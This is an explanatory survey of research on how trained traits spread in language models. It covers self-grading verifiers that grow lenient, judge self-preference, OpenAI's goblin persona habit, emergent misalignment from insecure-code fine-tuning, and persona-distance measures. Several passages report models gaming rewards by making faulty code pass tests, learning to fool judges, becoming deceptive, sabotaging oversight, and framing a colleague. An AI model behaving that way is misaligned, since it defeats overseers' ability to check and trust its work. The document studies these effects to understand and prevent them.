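In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model using the scores it gave its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring answers. They kept a scoring example only if its scores agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of 5. Training with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raised the probability of the highest-scoring answer relative to the lowest. The resulting model wrote and scored answers for the next round.

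This design gives the model little direct incentive to grade its own answers leniently. The scores stay fixed while the model trains on its answers, and only the ranking of answers to the same prompt matters. Raising every score by half a point would not change that ranking unless some scores reached the maximum.

Training on examples of scoring raised the network's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of training on self-graded answers then raised it to 80.4% and 81.7%, although neither round included new scoring examples. Training the network to answer therefore also made it slightly better at grading, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the model becoming better at following instructions in general. The average answer also grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552, so some of the apparent improvement in answering may reflect a preference for length. Yuan and colleagues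 expected the gains to level off with further rounds.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trained the verifier, so that it would keep improving. Its model, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had a third role, the meta-judge, which compared two of the verifier's written judgements of the same answer. DPO then trained the verifier to write judgements more like the preferred ones. After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the meta-judge, it reached 35.5%.

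The evidence that the verifier's judgement improved is weaker. The researchers used GPT-4 to pick the better answer in 170 pairs. Without verifier training, the model agreed with GPT-4 56.5% of the time after the first round and 53.0% after the fourth, barely better than guessing. With verifier training, agreement rose from 56.5% to 57.4%. In a second test, the model chose the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 compared the two. By the fourth round, the model agreed with GPT-4 about 64% of the time with or without verifier training. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last.

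The verifier became more lenient. Before training, it gave answers written by the original Llama model an average score of 4.1. After two rounds of verifier training, it gave answers from the same source an average of more than 4.7. Better answers can't explain the increase, because the model writing them hadn't changed.

The meta-judge's choices also changed between the first and second rounds. When two judgements gave different scores, the share of cases in which it chose the higher one rose from 63% to 97.7%. When the scores were equal, the share in which it chose whichever judgement came first rose from 48% to 88%. No reward had trained the meta-judge directly, so these changes probably came through the shared weights. The researchers stopped training the verifier after the second round because the preference for the first position was preventing further improvement.

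### Do networks favour their own answers?

A network that grades its own work could also develop self-preference, a tendency to score its own answers above equally good answers by other models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures it by having several models rank the same answers. For an answer written by model $j$, the bias is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j,$$

where $J$ is the number of models and $r_k$ is the rank that model $k$ gives the answer, with 1 the best. If the other models place the answer third on average and its own model places it first, the bias is 2. A model that writes good answers doesn't look biased by this measure, because the other models rank its answers highly as well.

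Only eight of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) favoured their own answers, while nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no bias. Some apparent self-preference is poor judgement, because a model that can't solve a problem may not recognise that its own answer is wrong. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adjusted for this, measured self-preference on MATH500 fell by nearly 99%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, self-preference remained statistically significant in seven of 11 models.

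These measurements were made on finished models, so they don't show whether joint training as solver and verifier causes self-preference. There is some evidence that fine-tuning can increase it. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites 2024 experiments by Panickssery and colleagues in which fine-tuning strengthened models' ability to recognise their own text and their preference for it.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) comes closer to testing self-grading. Gemma-3-12B-it wrote answers to school mathematics problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. In three of five runs, its approval rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while the share of correct answers didn't change significantly. The share of wrong answers it approved rose from 54% before training to between 75% and 82% afterwards.

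Self-preference can't account for all of this increase. When a different model, Qwen3-4B, judged answers from two of these runs, its approval of wrong answers also rose, from 35% to 62% in one run and 64% in the other. The solver had evidently learned to write wrong answers that could mislead other judges too. Researchers could test for self-preference directly by measuring the rank bias before and after joint training, and comparing the change with that in a copy trained only as a solver.

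### What anchors the verdicts

Self-grading worked best when something other than the verifier's approval helped decide what counted as correct. In the checklist experiments, this was a set of labelled verdicts. Huang and colleagues started from captions known to be right, so a caption with one altered detail was usually wrong. This check is weaker, because the rewards never compare the Verifier's verdict with the truth. Huang and colleagues warn that a shared Verifier can still reinforce its own mistakes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes part of its reward from fixed rules, because a model trained only on another model's scores can learn to raise them by praising itself.

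Human rankings at the start of training may not be enough to keep a model's scoring stable. The meta-rewarding model learned to score answers from such rankings, as Yuan and colleagues' model did, but its scores drifted upwards once the verifier began training on the model's own preferences.

The test-time experiments are a partial exception, because their labels came entirely from the network. A majority vote can still discourage the verifier from approving every answer. If it checks three different answers and only one matches the majority, it is penalized for approving the other two. But the vote adds no outside information about which answer is correct. Even with the verifier's help, only about 70% of the labels were correct late in training. When a label is wrong, training teaches the solver to give the wrong answer and the verifier to accept it.

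## Traits trained under one persona that appear under others

Some of the self-grading networks picked up an unwanted trait, such as leniency. Developers also train traits on purpose, for instance by rewarding a model for being playful when a prompt asks for a playful character. Such a trait can spread to the model's other personas, even though the developers expect it to appear only with that prompt.

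A persona prompt and a role prompt are the same kind of input to the network, but a role prompt sets a job, while a persona prompt sets a manner and sometimes values, and the user chooses the job. A developer can combine the two, for example by prompting a verifier to be harsh or kind. Habits may pass more easily between personas than between roles, because two personas answering the same question write more similar text than a solver and a verifier do.

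### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such trait, the use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", through several models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the words were especially common in conversations with users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's prompt for that personality described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", and the published part of the prompt doesn't mention goblins.

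Responses from the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other responses. The prompt alone could account for some of this difference, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

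Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as goblin mentions increased in answers given with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without it. For example, if the share of answers mentioning a goblin had doubled from 4% to 8% with the prompt, a share of 0.05% without it would have risen to about 0.1%.

If training made goblins more likely whatever the prompt, one would expect these equal proportions, because adding the same amount $\delta$ to the log-odds of a rare word multiplies its frequency by about $e^\delta$ in every context. The prompt still made goblins far more common, but what the model learned from the reward doesn't seem to have been confined to that prompt.

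OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to its coding tool Codex not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other animals unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

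### Shared weights or reused text

The habit of mentioning goblins could have spread beyond the Nerdy persona in two ways. First, training under the Nerdy prompt changes weights that every persona uses, so it can directly make goblins more common in other personas' outputs. Second, the model's outputs can become training data. If developers fine-tune a model on text that mentions goblins, without the prompt that first encouraged them, the model learns to mention goblins by default. OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs mention goblins, later outputs mention them more often, and fine-tuning on those outputs strengthens the habit again.

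There is some evidence for each route. The parallel rise with and without the prompt is evidence for shared weights, provided that the model wasn't fine-tuned on its own outputs between the measurements. OpenAI doesn't say whether it was. It also reports no control run without the Nerdy reward, so another reward could have contributed to the rise. The main evidence for the reuse of text is that GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may have affected it too.

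OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered the data, so if the behavior became less common in later models, we couldn't tell which change was responsible. To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on the model's outputs, researchers could start two runs from the same checkpoint. One would get the Nerdy reward but never train on its own outputs. The other would get no Nerdy reward but would be fine-tuned on the first model's Nerdy answers, with the persona prompt removed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) comes close to the second run, since its goblin dataset consists of answers a model wrote under a nerdy prompt.

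A model can pick up a trait from characters it writes about and show it in its default persona. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful character gives good advice until someone insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice. No story contained an AI. In ordinary conversations after this training, the default persona gave harmful advice to 16% of users who turned rude and to none who stayed polite. A copy trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to 0.9% of rude users. Fine-tuning on a persona's answers trains behaviour more directly than this, because the assistant itself is the speaker.

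### Emergent misalignment

A more worrying case involves no persona prompt. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and later published the work in *Nature*. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, compared with only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

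Models fine-tuned on insecure code became misaligned in other conversations, but models fine-tuned on secure code didn't, so coding practice alone wasn't the cause. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code also mostly stayed aligned when the requests presented it as material for a security course, so that writing it no longer implied bad intent. One explanation is that the misaligned models had learned what kind of character would write such code, and that this character then appeared in other conversations.

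At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but the matching sets of right answers didn't. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

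They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. The model trained only on its own outputs and never imitated text from a misaligned model, so a reward can spread a trait widely without any reuse of outputs as fine-tuning data. Some of the trained models referred to a "bad boy persona" or similar characters in their written reasoning.

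In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the insecure-code and secure-code training on four models. GPT-4o scored the answers to the eight original questions for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Alignment, before | Alignment, secure code | Alignment, insecure code | Coherence, before | Coherence, secure code | Coherence, insecure code |
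|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

The result is clearest in GPT-4o, whose alignment fell by 25 points while its answers stayed coherent. In Qwen3-235B, even training on secure code lowered alignment by 11 points and halved coherence, so part of that model's apparent change in disposition may be a loss of ability.

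### How well the effect replicates

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less often in other models. They fine-tuned 12 open models on secure or insecure code, twice each, and asked them to complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Given an opening about someone who had betrayed the speaker's trust, DeepSeek-V3.1 described ending the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, but threatening the person with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly less aligned after training on insecure code than on secure code in both runs.

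Both have more than 200 billion parameters, but the effect also occurs in smaller models. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced broad misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with risky financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice then appeared to realign the model, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

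The educational control doesn't always work either. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the original code, the insecure versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%. These rates are low, and the difference is the opposite of what we would expect if implied intent drove the effect.

Nadaf also measured the effect of the first training step. For each unrelated question, let $M$ be the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. By the first-order rule, the step on insecure code raised $M$ more than the step on the educational version in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. But the difference was only about 7% of the increase common to both, and relative to its size, a step on ordinary chat raised $M$ more than either. So the implied intent affects the update from the start, but a single step can't explain why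 one dataset leads to broad misalignment and another doesn't.

A single misalignment rate can also hide which behaviours changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out questions on the subject of the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice wasn't tested on medical questions. They also tracked capability, coherence and refusals. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. For 12 of the datasets, they trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences in behaviour could be due to chance.

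### Reward hacking that spreads

The training data in these experiments was deliberately bad. In more realistic training, a model may learn reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task, for example by making a faulty program pass its tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack the company's own coding exercises also became misaligned in unrelated tests. The researchers had first told the models about possible hacks, in the prompt or through synthetic documents.

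Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion on programming problems that allowed three hacks. In one version, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most settings. In the other version, the models had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the hacks, and only the Olmo models learned to use them.

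Misalignment followed less reliably. Averaged over six tests, the share of misaligned behaviour was between 4.0% and 6.4% in four prompted runs with some of the worst examples, and between 5.7% and 12.8% in the four Olmo runs with synthetic documents. The highest average came mostly from one test, in which the 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague 65% of the time. A second run of the same model did so 39% of the time. On questions from the original insecure-code study, the first run gave misaligned answers only 2.5% of the time, so hacking had hardly made the model malicious in every setting.

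To isolate the effect of hacking, the team trained the same models with the hacks disabled. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic documents was clearly more misaligned than its control. The difference was less clear for the smaller Olmo, whose control also became more misaligned. In some models, the synthetic documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't seen in their models.

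Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect. A model that learned to hack real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Both behaviors are similar to hacking, which works only if the program that checks the answer doesn't detect it. A trait may therefore spread first to situations where it would serve a similar purpose.

### A worse character or blurred characters

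The usual explanation for emergent misalignment is that training moves the default persona towards a worse character that the model had already learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues looked for this character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, where strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

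Before any harmful training, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses after a prompt that called the speaker reckless and after one that called the speaker cautious, and recorded the directions in which its activations differed. Removing these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the recorded directions to the model without fine-tuning it made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn that behaviour without becoming more broadly misaligned.

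Costa and Vicente propose that training also causes persona-model collapse, in which the machinery that represents characters is damaged and the model expresses them more crudely and less consistently. They asked each of their models to play 100 people, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and to rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5 as each one, repeating every question ten times.

Training on insecure code made GPT-4o's answers more extreme. The share of its ratings at 0 or 5 was 19% before training, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Its answers also became less consistent, which Costa and Vicente measure with $R = 1/\bar{\sigma}$, where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average standard deviation of repeated answers to one question by one persona. $R$ fell by 75% on average after insecure code, so answers varied about four times as much. It also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of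 the drop came from fine-tuning itself. After secure code, answers that varied usually moved by one point, while after insecure code they more often moved by two or more.

These changes don't look like a general failure to follow instructions. GPT-4o answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple test of looking up numbers in a table, before and after either kind of training. No model showed a clear loss on MMLU. However, the Qwen models' low coherence scores suggest some wider damage that these short-answer tests would miss.

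A simple switch to a villain persona doesn't explain all the results either. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. Most of the insecure models, with no character to play, rated nearly everything high, including care and fairness.

It is less clear whether "collapse" is the right word. The personas became cruder, but the spread between them grew by an average of 70%, because more of them chose opposite ends of the scale. If the model could no longer tell them apart, their average answers should have moved closer together.

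Costa and Vicente's best evidence for merging comes from inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activity for 1,000 persona prompts and calculated the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Ten equally important directions give a ratio of 10, and a single dominant one gives a ratio near 1. In the last layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after secure code. Averaged over all layers, the two kinds of training differed by only half a point. This is modest support from one run of each kind, in a model whose open-ended answers had become much less coherent.

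The two explanations are compatible, but the evidence for a shift towards a worse character is stronger, because researchers could produce and suppress misalignment by changing the relevant features. Costa and Vicente suggest separating the explanations by fine-tuning on harmful data while penalising any change in how the model plays its personas. If the default persona still became misaligned, the shift wouldn't depend on collapse.

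### From personas to working roles

None of these studies deliberately trains a trait in a planner, critic or verifier and then measures it in another role. The closest cases are unintended effects in studies of other questions. Examples include replies without reasoning, which spread from SPIRAL's game players to its mathematics solver; the meta-judge's growing bias towards the first judgement it was shown; and the tendency to evaluate in Ruan and colleagues' critic-trained model.

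Research on misalignment suggests that a trait may spread less to a new task than to a new subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the task and the subject separately. Misalignment remained substantial when only the subject changed, but dropped sharply when the task changed, even between similar subjects. Planning, solving and checking are different tasks, so a trait trained in one of them might spread less than the goblins did.

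But this protection depends on the model treating its roles as different tasks. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026) gave a model three roles in competition mathematics. One was to solve the problem, another to check the solution without solving it again, and the third only to format the answer. Only 34.2% of turns matched the assigned role, and the roles overlapped in function by 58.3%. If a verifier spends much of its time solving, some of the habits that training rewards in it are solving habits.

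A model that scores another model's outputs can also pass on its traits through the scores. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge model a favourite animal, by prompt or by fine-tuning, and had it score lists of invented words or numbers. A separate copy of the same base model wrote the lists and was trained on the scores with GRPO, without ever seeing the judge's text. In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, the trained copy's preference shifted reliably towards the judge's animal, compared with a run whose judge preferred a different one.

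The shifts were small. For a typical shift, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the runs, and the animals the model chose hardly changed. Still, when the judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these traits also appeared in the writer's answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges built on a different model family. If a verifier and the solver it scores started from the same model, separate weights may therefore not be enough to keep the verifier's traits out of the solver.

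A direct test for roles could copy the logic of the goblin case. Researchers would reward a verifier for a harmless habit, such as using weather metaphors in its explanations, and count the metaphors in the solver's and planner's outputs before and after. A program would have to compute the solver's reward, so that the verifier's scores couldn't pass on the habit, and no outputs could be used as fine-tuning data. If the metaphors then increased in the solver's or planner's outputs, compared with a run without the extra reward, the increase would have come through the shared weights. Training a separate adapter for each role should remove this increase.

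Developers already reward some outputs for a more consequential trait, honesty. OpenAI has experimented with "confessions", in which a model follows its main answer with a second output that earns reward only for honesty. Comparing the honesty of the main answers before and after this training would show whether a desirable trait can also spread from one role to another.

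## What decides how far a trained trait spreads

The goblin habit spread beyond the persona that OpenAI had rewarded for it, but some other trained traits appear almost only under the prompt used in training. Researchers have started looking for measurements that predict, before training, how far a trait will spread. One candidate is the distance inside the network between the training prompt's persona and the default persona. Traits seem to spread further when the two are close.

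### Measuring a persona inside the network

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The hidden state at the last token before the answer reflects the whole prompt, including the user's question and any persona. To isolate the persona, researchers average this hidden state over many questions or texts.

The researchers behind *The Persona Hierarchy Model* averaged over 10,000 web texts. Let $\mu_\ell(s)$ be the average hidden state in layer $\ell$ under prompt $s$, and $\mu_\ell(s_0)$ the average with no added system prompt, which brings out the default persona. The distance between the two personas is

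$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}}\left[1 - \cos\big(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_0)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a set of nine middle layers. The distance is 0 if the averages point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. In practice the distances can be tiny. A prompt made from the opening words of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, about a playful AI mentor, had a distance of only 0.022, so what matters is how one prompt compares with another.

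A persona vector measures a single trait instead of a whole prompt. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it. Given a short description of a trait, a program averages the model's hidden states over responses that show the trait and over responses that don't, then subtracts the second average from the first. Adding this vector to the hidden states while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also use the vector to monitor a model for changes in personality.

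The assistant axis measures how close a model is to its default persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found it by having three models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters. They averaged the hidden states for each character, then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the default assistant. The resulting direction was close to the one along which the characters differed most. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the default assistant at the other.

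Changing a model's position on this axis changes its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed a Qwen model away from the assistant end and prompted it to be an economist, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. When they stopped two models from drifting away from that end, harmful responses to persona-based attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

### Distance from the default persona

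*The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes that the default persona is a shared component that influences every other persona. Training under a prompt close to the default would change this component, so the trait would appear in every persona. Training under a distant prompt would mostly change something specific to that prompt.

A small experiment shows that a model's default behaviour can persist when a prompt tells it to behave differently. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without a system prompt to accept harmful requests. When a system prompt then told the model to refuse such requests, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none. Likewise, a prompt telling the original model to accept everything raised its acceptance rate only to 76.1%.

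For the main test, the team trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to show four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly in mathematics, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and writing programs that pass only the visible tests. They trained a separate adapter for each combination of model, behaviour and system prompt. With 15 system prompts, this gave 120 fine-tuned models.

They measured how closely a behaviour stayed with its training prompt by its narrowness,

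$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} B_j,$$

where $B_{\text{train}}$ is the behaviour's rate under the training prompt and $B_1, \dots, B_n$ are its rates under the other prompts, leaving out any that ask for the behaviour. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt, and in 50%, 30% and 10% under three others. The mean of those three is 30%, so the narrowness is 30 points. If the rate were 60% under every prompt, the narrowness would be 0. It would also be 0 if the model had learned nothing, so the rate under the training prompt matters too.

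Prompts further from the default gave narrower behaviours. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Distance therefore helps rank prompts, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained for Qwen and two-thirds for Llama. Some of the prompts also ask for one of the trained behaviours. As inoculation prompting shows, such prompts can confine a trait for reasons other than distance, which may account for part of the correlation.

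Narrowness can also miss the kind of spread that OpenAI saw. In the earlier example, goblin mentions doubled to 8% with the persona prompt and to 0.1% without it. The narrowness would be 7.9 points, almost the highest possible for a habit with an 8% rate. For rare traits, researchers would also need to compare each rate with the rate before training.

### Which tokens carry the trait

The team then looked for the part of the input that a trained behaviour depends on. In a chat model's input, the system prompt comes first, then the user's question, and then a few fixed tokens that open the assistant's turn. These tokens are the same under every persona.

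In activation patching, researchers replace some of a network's hidden states with those from another run and see whether its behaviour changes. Here the replacements came from the untrained model reading the same input. If a trained model mentions goblins less often when researchers replace its hidden states at the system prompt, the habit depends on how training changed those states.

Goblin habits that stayed narrow depended mostly on the system prompt. Those trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely and depended mostly on the opening tokens. Reward hacking showed a similar pattern. In a model trained to hack under the same helpful-assistant prompt, patching the opening tokens at one middle layer cut the hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

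This fits the idea of a shared component, because a change tied to tokens that appear in every conversation can affect every persona. But the opening tokens come after the system prompt and the question, so their hidden states also contain information about both. Patching them shows where the behaviour passes through the network, but doesn't establish that it comes from a default persona.

### Moving a persona closer to the default

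Distance and spread could be correlated because distant prompts are unusual in other ways, so the team varied the distance and measured how the spread changed.

Researchers trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, then again under another prompt. The first stage reduced the narrowness of the final habit from 63.5 points to 4.8, averaged over three prompts. This drop exaggerates the effect because the first stage had already spread the habit, and after that stage alone the model mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts.

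A fairer comparison counts only the second stage's gains, which were 32.6 points under its own prompt and 21.6 points under the others, so about two-thirds of the gain spread. When the second stage was run without the first, the rate under the other prompts was only 0.4%. Prior training therefore broadened the later spread, though strengthening an existing habit may be easier than creating one.

Training two different behaviours avoids most of this problem. When the first stage trained a goblin behaviour and the second trained sycophancy, the narrowness of the sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The first stage had also moved the later prompts closer to the default.

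Next, the team deliberately changed a persona by training the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under the playful-mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt. They then trained each behaviour under that prompt. For comparison, they made the mentor imitate other personas, or one unrelated persona imitate another.

| First stage | Mentor's distance from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, sycophancy | Narrowness, reward hacking |
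|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor imitates amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor imitates angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor imitates competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo imitates amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Imitating the default broadened the spread most for all three behaviours. For reward hacking, the effect was large, and the unrelated training didn't reproduce it. For sycophancy, the unrelated training alone lowered narrowness by 9 points, so some of the effect comes from extra training of any kind. For goblins, narrowness fell by only a sixth although the distance fell by 94%, so something other than distance must have stopped that habit from spreading further.

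Another, simpler reading of these results is that a trait spreads to any prompt that leaves the network in a state similar to the one in which the trait was trained. The default would then matter only because many ordinary prompts resemble it. Training the mentor to respond like the default would teach the model to ignore the mentor prompt, so the model couldn't tie a new trait to that prompt. Measuring the distance between every training prompt and every test prompt would help separate the two accounts. If those distances predicted the spread better than distance from the default did, there would be less need for a hierarchy.

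### Spread from one subject to another

A trait can also spread from one subject to another while the prompt stays the same. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject, then measured the trait on other subjects. They varied the learning rate, the length of training and other settings, which produced many versions of each model with the trait at different strengths.

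Plotted as ordinary percentages, the rates inside and outside the training subject need not follow a straight line, because neither can go below 0% or above 100%. The probit scale stretches out the two ends. It replaces each rate with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 98% becomes about 2, and 16% becomes −1. On this scale, the rates approximately follow

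$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate to the probit scale, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the line's intercept and slope.

For example, if $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe home repair advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the repair rate would rise to 50%.

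For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fit all five models. For medical advice and home repairs, the line explained 97% of the variation on the probit scale. When the researchers left a model out of the fit, predictions for that model were less accurate, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. For some pairs, the prediction was worse than using the left-out model's own average.

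Changing the learning rate moves a model along the line, because it changes how strongly the model learns the trait. Unsafe advice is rare in both subjects at a very low learning rate and common in both at a higher one. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, and the size of the adapter barely changed the slope. A developer who uses these settings to reduce the spread will therefore usually weaken the trait in the training subject too.

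Training only some of the layers did change the slope. For medical advice and home repairs, it was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. They also matched runs by how common the trait was in the training subject. When the trait's rate there was at least 50%, training the last three layers made it less common outside that subject in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 percentage points.

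One possible reason is that every later layer uses the output of the first layers, so changing the first layers can affect how the network represents many kinds of question. A change in the last layers can affect only the final steps towards an answer, which may be more specific to the subject. But the study does not establish the cause. When the researchers added an "unsafe" direction to the hidden states instead of training the weights, adding it in the middle layers had the strongest effect, and the slope didn't fall steadily with depth.

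Sycophancy was an exception, appearing at nearly the same rate in every subject whichever layers the researchers trained. The effect of depth also extends beyond dispositions, since accuracy at answering questions about a passage showed a similar pattern when the passages changed in source or language.

### Naming the trait in the training prompt

Developers often can't remove every example of an unwanted trait from the training data. Inoculation prompting leaves the examples in place and adds an instruction to show the trait. After training, the developer removes the instruction, and the model shows the trait less than it would have otherwise.

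In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without the capitals.

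The likely reason is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Suppose the model must choose between Spanish and English, and gives Spanish a probability of $p$. A Spanish example then exerts a push of $1-p$ on the log-odds of Spanish. The push is 0.99 if $p$ is 1% without the instruction, but only 0.05 if the instruction raises $p$ to 95%. Because the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training does little to make it more likely in general. The model still learns the capitals because they remain surprising.

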